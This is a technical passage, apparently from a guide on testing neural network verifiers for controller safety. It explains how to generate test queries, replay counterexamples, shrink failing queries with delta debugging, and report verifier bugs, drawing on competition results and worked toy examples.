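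In a closed loop, the tester can treat rounding as a disturbance and have the verifier allow for any error up to δ in each command. For the earlier toy system with u = −x and a control period of 0.5, the state halves in each period and an error of δ in the command adds at most δ/2, so the deviation from the exact trajectory never exceeds δ. If the controller chooses between advisories, the verifier has to follow both advisories whenever the two lowest scores are within 2δ of each other, as a validated simulation does.

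## Choosing and generating test queries

If one verifier wrongly returns unsat, comparison exposes the mistake only when another tool returns sat on the same query. The choice of queries therefore largely determines which bugs a differential test can find. Competition benchmarks, the obvious place to start, expose few errors. Ladner and colleagues list the penalties for the 2026 regular track. Excluding Agate, which had a counterexample bug, the other 12 tools received 180 penalties, against 24,126 results counted as correct. The tables don't separate penalties for false safe verdicts from those for invalid or missing counterexamples.

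### Why ordinary benchmarks expose few errors

Many of the queries are too easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack, a fast search that follows the network's gradients towards a counterexample, and then tries linear bound propagation without branch and bound. This solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries. On these queries, a mistake in another verifier's branching code may never affect the verdict, because the verifier can finish before it needs that code.

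An unsound method can score well. SobolBox samples the network, pushes the most extreme outputs further by optimisation, and returns unsat if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. The true range may be larger, and the tool's own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Still, 204 of them counted as correct, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and SobolBox received only two penalties. The absence of penalties on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound.

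Other queries are so hard that only one tool answers them. In 2023, Marabou returned unsat for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers (attention-based image networks), and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

The same situation arose in 2026, when ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat for all 200 queries of the vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN came second with 123, and again no tool found a counterexample, so up to 77 of ACT's verdicts have no support from another tool. Comparing verdicts cannot show whether these are correct. They may all be, and ACT checks its computed bounds against sampled runs, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

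How people select queries can make this worse. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark removed queries for which an attack found a counterexample. They warn in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal soundness errors. For a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images, the same team kept some queries with counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to help identify unsound results. Mistakes are much easier to see where counterexamples are common. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, tools found counterexamples for 662 of 1,080 queries, and that benchmark accounted for 140 of the 180 penalties.

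### Mutated queries

A tester can generate new queries by changing old ones. Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, did this for neural network verifiers and compared the verdicts. DeepGalaxy starts with a pool that contains one query and repeats four steps:

1. Select a query from the pool. The selection can be random, take the most recent addition, or mix the two methods.
2. Apply a randomly chosen mutation to the network or the specification.
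3. Run every verifier on the new query.
4. Report a bug if two results differ. Otherwise, add the new query to the pool.

Mutated queries go back into the pool, so the changes accumulate. Five mutation rules change the network and four change the specification. The table shows each rule applied to the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with the query "0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 1.5", whose correct verdict is unsat.

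| Rule | Example | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to weights | ReLU(1.6x) − ReLU(x − 1) | sat |
| Shuffle a neuron's incoming weights | −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), by shuffling the output's weights | unsat |
| Block a neuron's effect on the next layer | ReLU(x) | sat |
| Reverse the sign of a neuron's input | ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x) | sat |
| Switch two neurons in a layer | ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) | unsat |
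| Add to a constant | f(x) ≥ 1.7 | unsat |
| Subtract from a constant | f(x) ≥ 0.8 | sat |
| Remove a constant | x ≥ 0, with no upper limit | unsat |
| Switch two constants | 2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | unsat, as no such x exists |

Xie and Zhang started from a network that recognises handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and a robustness property that allowed perturbations of up to 0.1. They tested Marabou, which uses constraint solving, and two tools based on bounds, ERAN and Neurify. Each round took 39.6 seconds on average. They reported two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one. The other three bugs were unconfirmed when the paper appeared.

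Xie and Zhang count crashes as bugs and don't say which of the five bugs were crashes and which were wrong verdicts. The difference matters for a safety claim, because a verifier that crashes cannot certify an unsafe controller. The five bugs may not include any false proofs.

As published, the algorithm reports any two different results as a bug, even if one is unknown and the other is unsat. Xie and Zhang also treat a tool that differs from all the others as the faulty one, although the majority can be wrong.

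Mutation is an easy way to produce unusual queries, such as those with empty or unbounded input regions, and seems best suited to finding crashes and mistakes in reading files. However, the mutated networks can soon stop resembling real controllers. Xie and Zhang add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is large compared with the weights of many trained networks. After several such changes, the network's outputs may be so erratic that an attack finds a counterexample immediately. For a controller, noise of about 1 per cent of the typical weight in each layer would be more useful.

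### Equivalent queries

The correct verdict for a mutated query isn't known in advance, so a tester needs at least two tools that return a verdict to compare. But if a change preserves the function the network computes, the correct verdict must also stay the same, so the tester can check a single tool by comparing its verdicts before and after the change.

A tester can create an equivalent query with a simple change, such as swapping two neurons in a layer together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. A tester can also double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, since ReLU(2z)/2 = ReLU(z). These changes don't make the query harder in principle, but they may alter the order in which a verifier processes the neurons.

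ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a query harder by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes. A stable neuron's input doesn't change sign anywhere in the input region, so the neuron behaves linearly there and is easy for a verifier to handle.

The toy network shows how this can work. On [0, 2], its first neuron, ReLU(x), is stable. One equivalent replacement is

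ReLU(1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)).

The expression inside the outer ReLU is 1 + (x − 1) = x when x is above 1, and 1 − (1 − x) = x when x is below 1. The replacement therefore equals ReLU(x) for every x, but both new inner neurons switch at x = 1. The verifier now has three undecided neurons instead of one.

This is enough to defeat linear bound propagation on the query f(x) ≥ 1.5. On [0, 2], the new neuron ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2, and ReLU(1 − x) is at least β(1 − x) for any slope β between 0 and 1. The original second neuron is at least α(x − 1), as before. The outer ReLU has no effect here, because its input is never negative. The bound becomes

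f(x) ≤ 1 + x/2 − β(1 − x) − α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is 1 − β + α at x = 0 and 2 + β − α at x = 2. These values add up to 3 whatever the slopes, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more. The verifier returned unsat immediately for the original network, where α = 1 gave a bound of 1, but for the rewritten network it returns unknown until it splits the input at x = 1.

This turns an easy query into a test of the branching code while keeping the real controller's function. If a tool returns unsat for one version and a valid counterexample for the other, the unsat verdict is wrong, unless the property holds by such a small margin that rounding differences between the versions could change the answer. A timeout on the harder version is not evidence about soundness. Agreement between the versions does not prove the verdict right, because the tool may make the same mistake on both.

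ReluSplitter's benchmark was in the competition's extended track in 2025 and the regular track in 2026. It has 120 queries, both original and rewritten, based on ACAS Xu and three sets of image networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 120, as did Vibecheck, a new verifier written with an AI coding assistant. Bright solved 82 and NNV 57. Apart from Agate, no tool received a penalty, so the benchmark separated fast tools from slow ones but did not expose a wrong verdict.

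Nested queries can also check a tool against itself. If a tool proves a property for an input region, it must not find a violation in a smaller region inside it. Likewise, if it proves that an output never reaches 1.2, it must not find an input where the output reaches 1.3.

### Logical formulas as networks

Equivalent queries can reveal contradictory verdicts, but a query with a known answer exposes a false verdict even when only one tool responds. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark provides queries with known answers by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The benchmark contains 50 random formulas that are true for some assignment of the variables and 50 that are true for none. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables, and one to five times as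 many clauses as variables.

For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The query requires y₁ ≥ 1, which means the formula is true, and y₂ ≤ 0, which means every input is exactly 0 or 1. The correct verdict is sat if some assignment makes the formula true, and unsat otherwise.

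A case with two variables, a and b, needs only two literals in each clause:

(a or b) and (not a or not b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b).

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false, so the formula is never true. To build the network, give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For example, "a or b" is false only when both variables are 0, so its neuron is ReLU(1 − a − b). One suitable network, which may use different weights from the benchmark's, is

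y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b)

y₂ = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(2b − 1).

At all four assignments, one clause neuron outputs 1, so y₁ = 0. The point a = b = 0.5 gives y₁ = 1 but also y₂ = 1, which violates the second condition. The query is therefore unsat. A tool that ignored the condition on y₂ would return a = b = 0.5 as a counterexample.

Without the last two clauses, the formula is true when exactly one variable is true. Dropping their neurons gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 at a = 1 and b = 0, so the query becomes sat. In this version y₁ never exceeds 1, so a counterexample only just meets the threshold. If rounding put a verifier's upper bound for y₁ slightly below 1, the verifier would return a false unsat. This may explain the wrong verdicts that Tsao and Talbot found on this benchmark and attributed to rounding.

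In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 queries. CORA solved 99 and received its only penalty of the regular track on the other. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on these queries and none on the other 23 benchmarks. These 100 artificial queries were therefore a better test of CORA and SuperSimple than the other 3,000-plus queries.

SAT ReLU is good at exposing mistakes in case splitting and rounding, but its networks look nothing like trained controllers. They have a single hidden layer, and their counterexamples lie only at corners of the input box. They also contain no convolutions or other special layers, so they can't reveal bugs in how a tool handles those.

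### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests whether a verifier returns unsat when a counterexample exists but is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain such counterexamples. For each network, they chose 20 random input points, gave them random labels from two classes, and drew a box of permitted perturbations around each. In ten of the boxes, they chose a point to become a counterexample. Each of these points differs from the centre of its box by at least 98 per cent of the permitted amount in every coordinate, so it lies very close to a corner.

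Zhou and colleagues trained the network to give the wrong class at the chosen point and the right class everywhere else in the box, but these goals conflicted. They set a target lead of only 0.01 for the wrong class, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. To get the right class elsewhere, they used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and trains it on the inputs the attacks produce. Training only on the latest attack did not hide any counterexamples in their trials, so they also used the results of attacks from up to 300 recent rounds.

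They then attacked each finished network much harder, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and AutoAttack, a second collection of attacks. They kept a planted counterexample only if all of these attacks missed it. This left 206 queries with hidden counterexamples, spread over 26 networks of nine architectures. Another 260 queries have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every right answer is sat.

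SoundnessBench exposed false unsat verdicts in three verifiers:

| Verifier | Affected networks | False unsat verdicts | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | up to 10 | assumption about pooling windows |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | up to 10 | same assumption |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation and vision transformers | 29 | unknown, possibly its use of Gurobi |

Average pooling replaces each small window of values with their mean. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the distance from one window to the next as equal to the width of a window. When the two differed, it silently computed wrong bounds. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the queries. Comparing only α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT could have missed the bug, because both tools returned the same wrong verdict on some queries.

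PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false unsat verdicts, but they had fewer opportunities to give one. Neither supports vision transformers, and neither proved anything on the average pooling networks, even for queries without a planted counterexample.

Experiments with deliberate bugs also show that SoundnessBench can miss quite serious ones. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT so that they examined a smaller box than the query specified and also shrank the bounds inside the network. Shrinking by 3 per cent should already exclude the planted counterexample, which lies in the outermost 2 per cent of the box. Yet neither tool returned a false unsat until the reduction reached between 26 and 50 per cent, depending on the network, probably because the bounds were still too loose to complete a proof in the time allowed. In a second experiment, the tools randomly skipped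 some of the cases produced by branch and bound, and a false unsat appeared only when they skipped 38 to 45 per cent of them.

The competition included a SoundnessBench benchmark in its regular track in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received its only regular-track penalty there. But many of the counterexamples were no longer hidden. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found valid ones for 45 queries, and Vibecheck found them for 39. Such queries test the proof method only if the tester switches the attack off. The 2026 networks also use only standard layers that most tools support. They have no average pooling, so they would not have exposed the auto_LiRPA bug.

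SoundnessBench networks resemble controllers more than SAT ReLU networks do, because they are trained and have several layers. But they are trained on random labels for inputs of 10 to 75 random numbers, and their counterexamples occupy unusually small regions. For two of the networks, the average distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified input was less than 0.001, even though the boxes extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. Zhou and colleagues suggest training more networks with their method, and a controller project could apply it to the controller's architecture.

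### A mix for a controller project

Most test queries for a controller project should come from the controller itself, because these queries use its operators, its input scaling and the specifications that matter. The tester can make them much more sensitive to small errors in a verifier's bounds by choosing the thresholds carefully. A random threshold usually lies so far from the true limit that a slightly wrong bound still gives the right verdict. TLL Verify Bench, the competition's set of two-level lattice networks, draws its thresholds at random, so they are about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range. Five tools solved all 32 of its queries in 2026, including SobolBox, whose unsat verdicts are unsound by design.

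Thresholds just inside and just outside the best known output bound make better test queries. Let L be the largest output observed when running the network on inputs in the region, and U the smallest upper bound that a verifier has proved. For a small margin m, the tester asks whether the output can reach L − m and whether it can reach U + m. The correct verdict for the first query is certainly sat, because the input that produced L is a counterexample. The second should be unsat, and a valid counterexample would prove that U is wrong. The margin should be larger than any rounding error or tolerance in the comparison.

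For the toy network, L and U are both 1. Suppose that a faulty verifier computes upper bounds 5 per cent too low, so it concludes that f never exceeds 0.95:

| Query on [0, 2] | Right verdict | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 1.5 | unsat | unsat |
| f(x) ≥ 1.01 | unsat | unsat |
| f(x) ≥ 0.99 | sat | unsat |
| f(x) ≥ 0.8 | sat | sat or unknown |

Only the threshold just inside the bound exposes the fault. Here too, the tester should run the query with attacks both on and off.

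On a real controller, L and U usually differ. Thresholds between them have no known answer, but they are good queries for comparing tools because a small error in a bound is most likely to change the verdict there. The same method works for advisories if the tester adds a number s to one advisory's score. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, the conditions become Y_0 + s ≤ Y_i for every other advisory i, and the tester varies s until the verdict changes. In a closed loop, the tester can place the unsafe set so that a validated simulation just enters it, and then move it just beyond the computed enclosures.

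A first test set of 200 queries could be divided roughly as follows:

| Queries | Number |
|---|---|
| The controller's own properties, with thresholds just inside, just outside and in the gap | 100 |
| Equivalent versions of those queries, including split neurons | 40 |
| Versions of the controller with slightly changed weights | 30 |
| Small SAT ReLU formulas, half of them satisfiable | 20 |
| Planted counterexamples in networks with the controller's architecture | 10 |

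Including every kind of query matters more than the number of each. If the controller contains an unusual layer, such as average pooling with overlapping windows, the networks with planted counterexamples should contain the same layer with the same settings.

The queries should also vary in difficulty. For a benchmark of image classifiers in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each network. He then sampled from those that took up to 10 seconds, up to 100, up to 1,000, and longer. A controller project can do the same on a smaller scale, preferably using the running times of two unrelated tools, so that the selection doesn't favour queries that suit one method. When a query exposes a bug, the tester should keep the original and any reduced version, and rerun both on each new release of the tools.

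## Deciding which tool is wrong

When two verifiers return opposite verdicts on the same query, the investigation starts with the counterexample, because it is much easier to check than the unsat verdict.

### From a disagreement to a cause

For a network without a plant, the procedure is as follows:

1. Confirm that both tools read the same query. Compare checksums of the network and specification files, note which VNN-LIB version each tool read, and compare the parsed limits if the tools can print them.
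2. Run the network on the counterexample in a program that belongs to neither tool, such as ONNX Runtime.
3. Check the input against the input constraints.
4. Check the recomputed outputs against the output constraints.
5. Repeat the calculation in higher precision.
6. Assign a cause.

The replay program has to be independent because a tool that implements an operator wrongly will usually confirm its own counterexample. Replaying at higher precision shows whether the result depends on rounding. A ReLU network needs only multiplication, addition and comparison, and its stored weights are all fractions, so a short program can compute the output at one point without rounding. This takes little computation, even for an ACAS Xu network. Functions such as tanh can't be computed exactly this way, but a tester can enclose their values in very narrow intervals.

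For the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the query 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 0.8, the counterexample x = 0.9 passes every check, so a tool that returned unsat is wrong.

Suppose the counterexample had been x = 0.7, with a reported output of 0.85. ONNX Runtime gives an output of 0.7 for that input, so the counterexample is invalid and the tool that returned it has a fault. But the unsat verdict is still wrong, because x = 0.9 violates the property.

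| Verdicts | Replay | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| unsat and sat | valid counterexample | the unsat verdict is wrong |
| unsat and sat | invalid or missing counterexample | the sat verdict has no support, but the property is still open |
| unsat and sat | result depends on tolerance or precision | each tool may be right for its own arithmetic |
| sat and sat | at least one valid counterexample | the property is false |
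| sat and sat | no valid counterexample | the property is still open |
| unsat and unsat | nothing to replay | no sign of an error, but the tools may share one |
| unknown and any other | replay the counterexample, if there is one | no disagreement |

An invalid counterexample can still be a useful starting point. If rounding or faulty output code made it invalid, a real violation may be nearby. In the toy network, the output rises with x at 0.7, so a gradient attack from there soon reaches 0.8. If the attack finds nothing, the property remains undecided until someone checks the unsat verdict.

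### Majority voting

With more than two tools, the majority can be wrong, because the verdicts are not equally strong evidence. If nine tools return unsat and a tenth returns a valid counterexample, all nine are wrong, since a single violating input makes the property false. Siding with the majority, as Xie and Zhang did with their mutated queries, would give the wrong answer in this case.

A majority of tools reporting sat can be unreliable too. On the ground robot benchmark, all five tools returned counterexamples that failed when replayed in C. Going by the majority makes some sense only when no one has found a valid counterexample, and even then several tools may depend on the same library and so make the same mistake.

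### The competition's burden of proof

The organisers of the competition for network verifiers also settle disagreements between tools without a vote, by placing the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. Ladner and colleagues state that this tool's verdict is correct if and only if it produces a valid counterexample. This rule is practical because counterexamples are easy to check and the competition does not yet require proofs of unsat verdicts.

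The disadvantage is that an unsat verdict counts as correct unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that can't decide a query raises its expected score by guessing unsat if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. The chance is likely to be that low on benchmarks whose counterexamples are rare or hard to find. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as ground truth for benchmarks that have them, which would remove the benefit of guessing on SAT ReLU, for example.

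A counterexample file is supposed to contain the network's outputs as well as the input. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that some tools left the outputs out or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's, and that the rules were ambiguous about this. The organisers discarded all reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. They also published an alternative ranking with penalties for missing or incorrect outputs.

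Discarding the reported outputs is right for scoring. The input and the network determine the output, so the reported value adds no evidence, and a tool that miscalculates the network could otherwise get credit for violations that never happen. But the tester should keep the reported outputs for diagnosis. A difference of about a millionth from the recomputed outputs is probably due to rounding. A large difference suggests that the tool computes a different function or wrote the wrong input to the file.

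### Shrinking the failing query

Replay can identify a faulty tool but not the faulty code, and even an ACAS Xu network is too large to trace by hand. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) addresses this with delta debugging, which automatically simplifies an input that triggers a bug for as long as the bug persists. A smaller query runs faster and exercises less unrelated code.

Their program, also called DelBugV, takes a query, a verifier that gives a wrong answer on it (the suspect), and another verifier as an oracle. It makes one simplification to the network, reruns both verifiers, and keeps the change if the suspect still appears to be wrong. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. It stops when no change works or time runs out. It doesn't simplify the specification, because specifications are usually simple already.

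DelBugV has three ways to simplify a network, all guided by a counterexample from one of the tools:

- It can linearise a layer of ReLUs. Neurons that are active at the counterexample become the identity, and inactive ones become 0. The layer is then linear, so DelBugV combines it with the next one.
- It can do the same with a convolutional layer, after rewriting the convolution as an ordinary weight matrix.
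- It can merge two neurons in a layer. If both are active or both inactive, the new neuron gets the average of their incoming weights and biases, and DelBugV adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate. If only one is active, DelBugV deletes the other.

It tries convolutional layers first, then the other layers from the output backwards, and then pairs of neurons. In exact arithmetic, these changes preserve the output at the counterexample but alter it elsewhere. A verdict on the reduced network is therefore evidence about the verifier, not the controller.

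### A reduction by hand

Elsaleh and Katz illustrate their methods on a network with one input x, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output y, which makes eight neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(10 − 5x), a₂ = ReLU(−2.5 − 0.5x), a₃ = ReLU(7 − x)

b₁ = ReLU(0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃ + 8), b₂ = ReLU(0.5a₂ + 2), b₃ = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃)

y = 0.25b₁ + 2b₂ + 0.5b₃

Consider the query 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 5. On this range, y rises from 5 at x = 5 to 6 at x = 7 and then stays at 6, so x = 5 is the only counterexample. Suppose the suspect verifier has a parser bug that turns y ≤ 5 into y < 5, so it returns unsat.

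At x = 5, the first hidden layer outputs 0, 0 and 2. The neurons of the second layer then receive 4, 2 and −2, so b₁ and b₂ are active and b₃ is inactive. Linearising this layer gives

y = 0.25(0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃ + 8) + 2(0.5a₂ + 2) = 0.2a₁ + 0.75a₂ − 0.5a₃ + 6.

Five neurons remain. The output at x = 5 is still 5, and the suspect still returns unsat, so DelBugV keeps the change. In the first hidden layer, only a₃ is active at x = 5. Linearising that layer gives

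y = −0.5(7 − x) + 6 = 0.5x + 2.5.

Only the input and the output are now left. The suspect tool returns unsat for "5 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0.5x + 2.5 ≤ 5", although x = 5 is a solution. This solution lies exactly on the limit, and computers evaluate 0.5 × 5 + 2.5 without rounding, so a misread inequality is the most likely cause.

The reduced network is not equivalent to the original. At x = 10, for example, it outputs 7.5 instead of 6. If the bug had been in how the suspect verifier handles ReLUs, the last change would have made the bug disappear. DelBugV would then have gone back to the five-neuron network and tried to merge its hidden neurons.

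### Measured reductions

Elsaleh and Katz applied DelBugV to 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. Eleven of the networks came from ACAS Xu, and DelBugV shrank each of them from 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs, to between 6 and 13. It shrank the largest network, an image classifier, from 9,326 neurons to 12. The reductions range from 95 to 99 per cent. The paper gives an average of 96.8 per cent, although its individual results average about 97.6.

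Linearisation accounted for about two thirds of the reduction. The order in which DelBugV merged neurons mainly affected the effort required. In a separate test on five queries, 37 per cent of merges succeeded when tried in an arbitrary order. Starting with inactive neurons and preferring pairs with similar values raised this to 76 per cent, but the final sizes were about the same.

The shape of a reduced network can also help locate the bug. Six of the 13 have only an input and an output layer. They contain no ReLUs, so the remaining errors cannot come from how a tool relaxes or splits ReLUs. Another network shrank to 12 neurons but kept all eight layers, which suggests a bug that depends on those layers.

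A network with six neurons in total must have lost some of ACAS Xu's five inputs and five outputs. DelBugV presumably merged inputs as well. If so, the specification also had to change, but the published algorithm does not change it. Anyone who repeats the method should check this, since a mistake in adapting the specification could create a new disagreement.

### How far to trust the oracle

Elsaleh and Katz replay the counterexample to decide which tool to suspect. If it is valid, they suspect the tool that returned unsat; otherwise, they suspect the tool that returned sat. They use the other tool as the oracle. But an invalid counterexample does not prove that the oracle's unsat verdict is correct, as in the toy example with x = 0.7.

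The test that DelBugV applies after each change has a similar weakness. According to the published pseudocode, it keeps a change if the suspect returns an invalid counterexample or if the two tools return opposite verdicts. This covers four cases:

| Suspect | Oracle | What replay shows |
|---|---|---|
| sat, invalid counterexample | any result | the suspect is at fault |
| unsat | sat, valid counterexample | the suspect is wrong |
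| unsat | sat, invalid counterexample | the oracle is at fault, and the suspect may be right |
| sat, valid counterexample | unsat | the oracle is wrong |

DelBugV keeps the change in all four cases, but only the first two show an error in the suspect. In the other two, it may then shrink a query that exposes a bug in the oracle. Elsaleh and Katz call this a "flip" and consider it unlikely because each change is local. They suggest using several oracles that have to agree, but this is a form of voting, and the oracles could share a bug. Replaying every counterexample and rejecting the last two cases would be simpler and more reliable.

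If the suspect wrongly returns unsat, the tester may not need an oracle. The simplifications preserve the network's output at the counterexample that guides them, so that counterexample should still be valid on the smaller network. If replay confirms this, an unsat verdict from the suspect on the smaller network is wrong. DelBugV already has a mode without an oracle, but only for suspects that return invalid counterexamples.

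### Finding the cause

A valid counterexample can also help locate the code that caused a false unsat. The tester first shrinks the input box to that single point. If the tool still returns unsat, the parser or an operator is the likely cause. If it returns sat, the tester widens the box until the tool returns unsat again.

The tester then runs the network on the counterexample and compares the value of every neuron with the bounds that the tool computed for it. Correct bounds contain these values, so the tester looks for the mistake at the first layer where a value falls outside its bounds. If all the values are within their bounds, the mistake may be in the branching. Whenever the tool splits the problem, at least one part must contain the counterexample. The tester can follow that part through each split to find where the tool wrongly discards it or fails to examine it.

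For example, suppose a tool splits the toy network's box [0, 2] at x = 1 and never checks the left half. For the query f(x) ≤ 0.5, it returns unsat because f(x) = 1 everywhere on the right half. The point x = 0.25 is a valid counterexample, and its values lie within all the initial bounds, but it is in the half that the tool skipped. On the box [0.2, 0.3], the tool doesn't need to split, and it returns sat.

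| Cause | How it shows itself | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | the verdict is wrong even when the query fixes every input | compare the parsed limits with the file, or rewrite the file in an equivalent form |
| Operator | the tool's output at a point differs clearly from ONNX Runtime's | test the layer on its own |
| Solver tolerance | the counterexample misses a limit by a tiny amount, or the verdict changes when the threshold moves slightly | tighten the tolerance or change the solver |
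| Bound computation | a neuron's value lies outside its computed range | compare values and bounds layer by layer |
| Branching that skips a region | the initial bounds are correct, but no examined part contains the counterexample | list the parts, or narrow the box |
| Counterexample output | unsat verdicts are right, but most counterexamples fail replay | compare the file with the input the tool held in memory |

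These causes can overlap. The average pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, for instance, was a mistake in computing bounds for one particular operator.

External solvers complicate the diagnosis. Marabou wrongly proved vision transformers safe in 2023 after computing bounds and then passing the remaining problem to Gurobi. Brix and colleagues note that Gurobi can report "Infeasible" where counterexamples are expected. A tester with a valid counterexample can insert its values into the constraints that the solver received. If the values satisfy every constraint, the solver's answer is wrong. If they clearly break one, the verifier encoded the network or the query incorrectly.

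### Agate's counterexamples

Agate's results in the 2026 competition are a good example of a bug in counterexample output. On ACAS Xu, Ladner and colleagues list 85 accepted unsat verdicts for Agate, no accepted sat verdicts and 46 penalties. Other tools found counterexamples for 47 of the 186 queries. On the two-level lattice networks, Agate received 12 penalties, the same as the number of queries that have counterexamples. Over the whole regular track, it had 254 accepted unsat verdicts and no accepted sat verdicts.

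Mistakes in the bounds are unlikely to cause this pattern, because they would make unsat verdicts wrong but leave the counterexamples valid. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the post-processor, the code that prepares them for output. He has since fixed it and improved the test suite to catch such errors.

The same pattern can have a less serious cause. In 2024, NeuralSAT solved all 15 safe queries on the lattice networks and was penalized on each of the 17 unsafe ones. Brix and colleagues later explained that NeuralSAT and CORA had been penalized for correct results in an unexpected format. When a tool fails on nearly every sat verdict, a tester should therefore open the counterexample files before looking for a bug in the verification algorithm.

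The post-processor may not explain all of Agate's penalties, and Shriver describes it only as a contributing cause. Agate received one penalty on nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, although α,β-CROWN returned unsat for all 194 queries. On a power grid benchmark, Agate received 15 penalties, but α,β-CROWN's results show that at most seven queries could have a counterexample. On a benchmark of image generators, Agate received 18 penalties, but the same tool's results show that at most 13 queries could have one.

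If those unsat verdicts are right, at least 14 of Agate's penalties concern queries that have no counterexample, so the post-processor cannot have corrupted a valid one. Rounding or Agate's lack of support for strict inequalities might explain some of these cases. A tester could replay the inputs that Agate held in memory before the post-processor ran. If they are valid, the post-processor is at fault; otherwise, the error occurred earlier.

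### Writing the bug report

A developer should be able to reproduce the wrong verdict in a few minutes. For the query reduced by hand above, the core of a report might read:

```
Network:    y = 0.5x + 2.5 (reduced.onnx)
Query:      5 <= x <= 10 and y <= 5 (reduced.vnnlib)
Returned:   unsat
Expected:   sat
Reason:     x = 5 gives y = 5 in ONNX Runtime and in exact arithmetic
Ruled out:  ReLUs and branching (the network has none, and
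            the verdict is the same with x fixed at 5)
```

The tester should attach both files, the original query and a short script that replays the counterexample. The original is necessary because the reduced query may trigger a different bug in the same tool, so fixing one may not fix the other.

The report should also give the exact command, the tool's version or commit, its settings, the versions of any external solvers, the number format, whether the tool ran on a CPU or a GPU, and the seed if the tool uses random numbers. Counterexamples need nine significant digits to identify a 32-bit floating-point number exactly and 17 to identify a 64-bit one. With fewer digits, rounding can move a counterexample that is close to a limit to the wrong side of it.

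A bug report about an invalid counterexample should give the input, the constraint it violates and the recomputed outputs. It should leave the correct verdict open rather than state "Expected: unsat", because the property may still be false.

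## Checking a safe verdict directly

A safe verdict, unlike a counterexample, normally comes with nothing the tester can replay. This is a problem when only one tool reaches a verdict, or when one tool returns unsat and the other's counterexample turns out to be invalid. A third verifier would only add another unsupported verdict. The tester can compare the verifier's internal bounds with real runs of the network, or use a verifier that writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

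The asymmetry between sat and unsat is partly mathematical. For an ACAS Xu query, five input values are enough to prove sat. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a method for writing similarly short proofs of every unsat verdict would show that NP equals coNP, settling a major open problem in complexity theory. Such a method may well be impossible, so a proof of unsat can be extremely long.

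### Comparing runs with bounds

Comparing neuron values with a verifier's bounds helps locate the cause of a false unsat, but it can also find errors without a counterexample. If any input in the region gives a neuron a value outside the verifier's bounds, that proves an error, even if the final verdict is right. This test, known as concrete-abstract consistency, checks concrete values from running the network against the verifier's abstract bounds. It works like the trajectory test on closed-loop enclosures and doesn't need a second verifier.

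Suppose a verifier uses linear bounds for the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2]. With z = x − 1, the correct upper line for the second neuron is (z + 1)/2. A programmer forgets the constant, so the tool uses z/2 and computes a maximum of 0.5 for the second neuron. The lower bound for f becomes x − (x − 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0.5. The upper bound for f is still 1, because it depends on the second neuron's lower line, which is correct.

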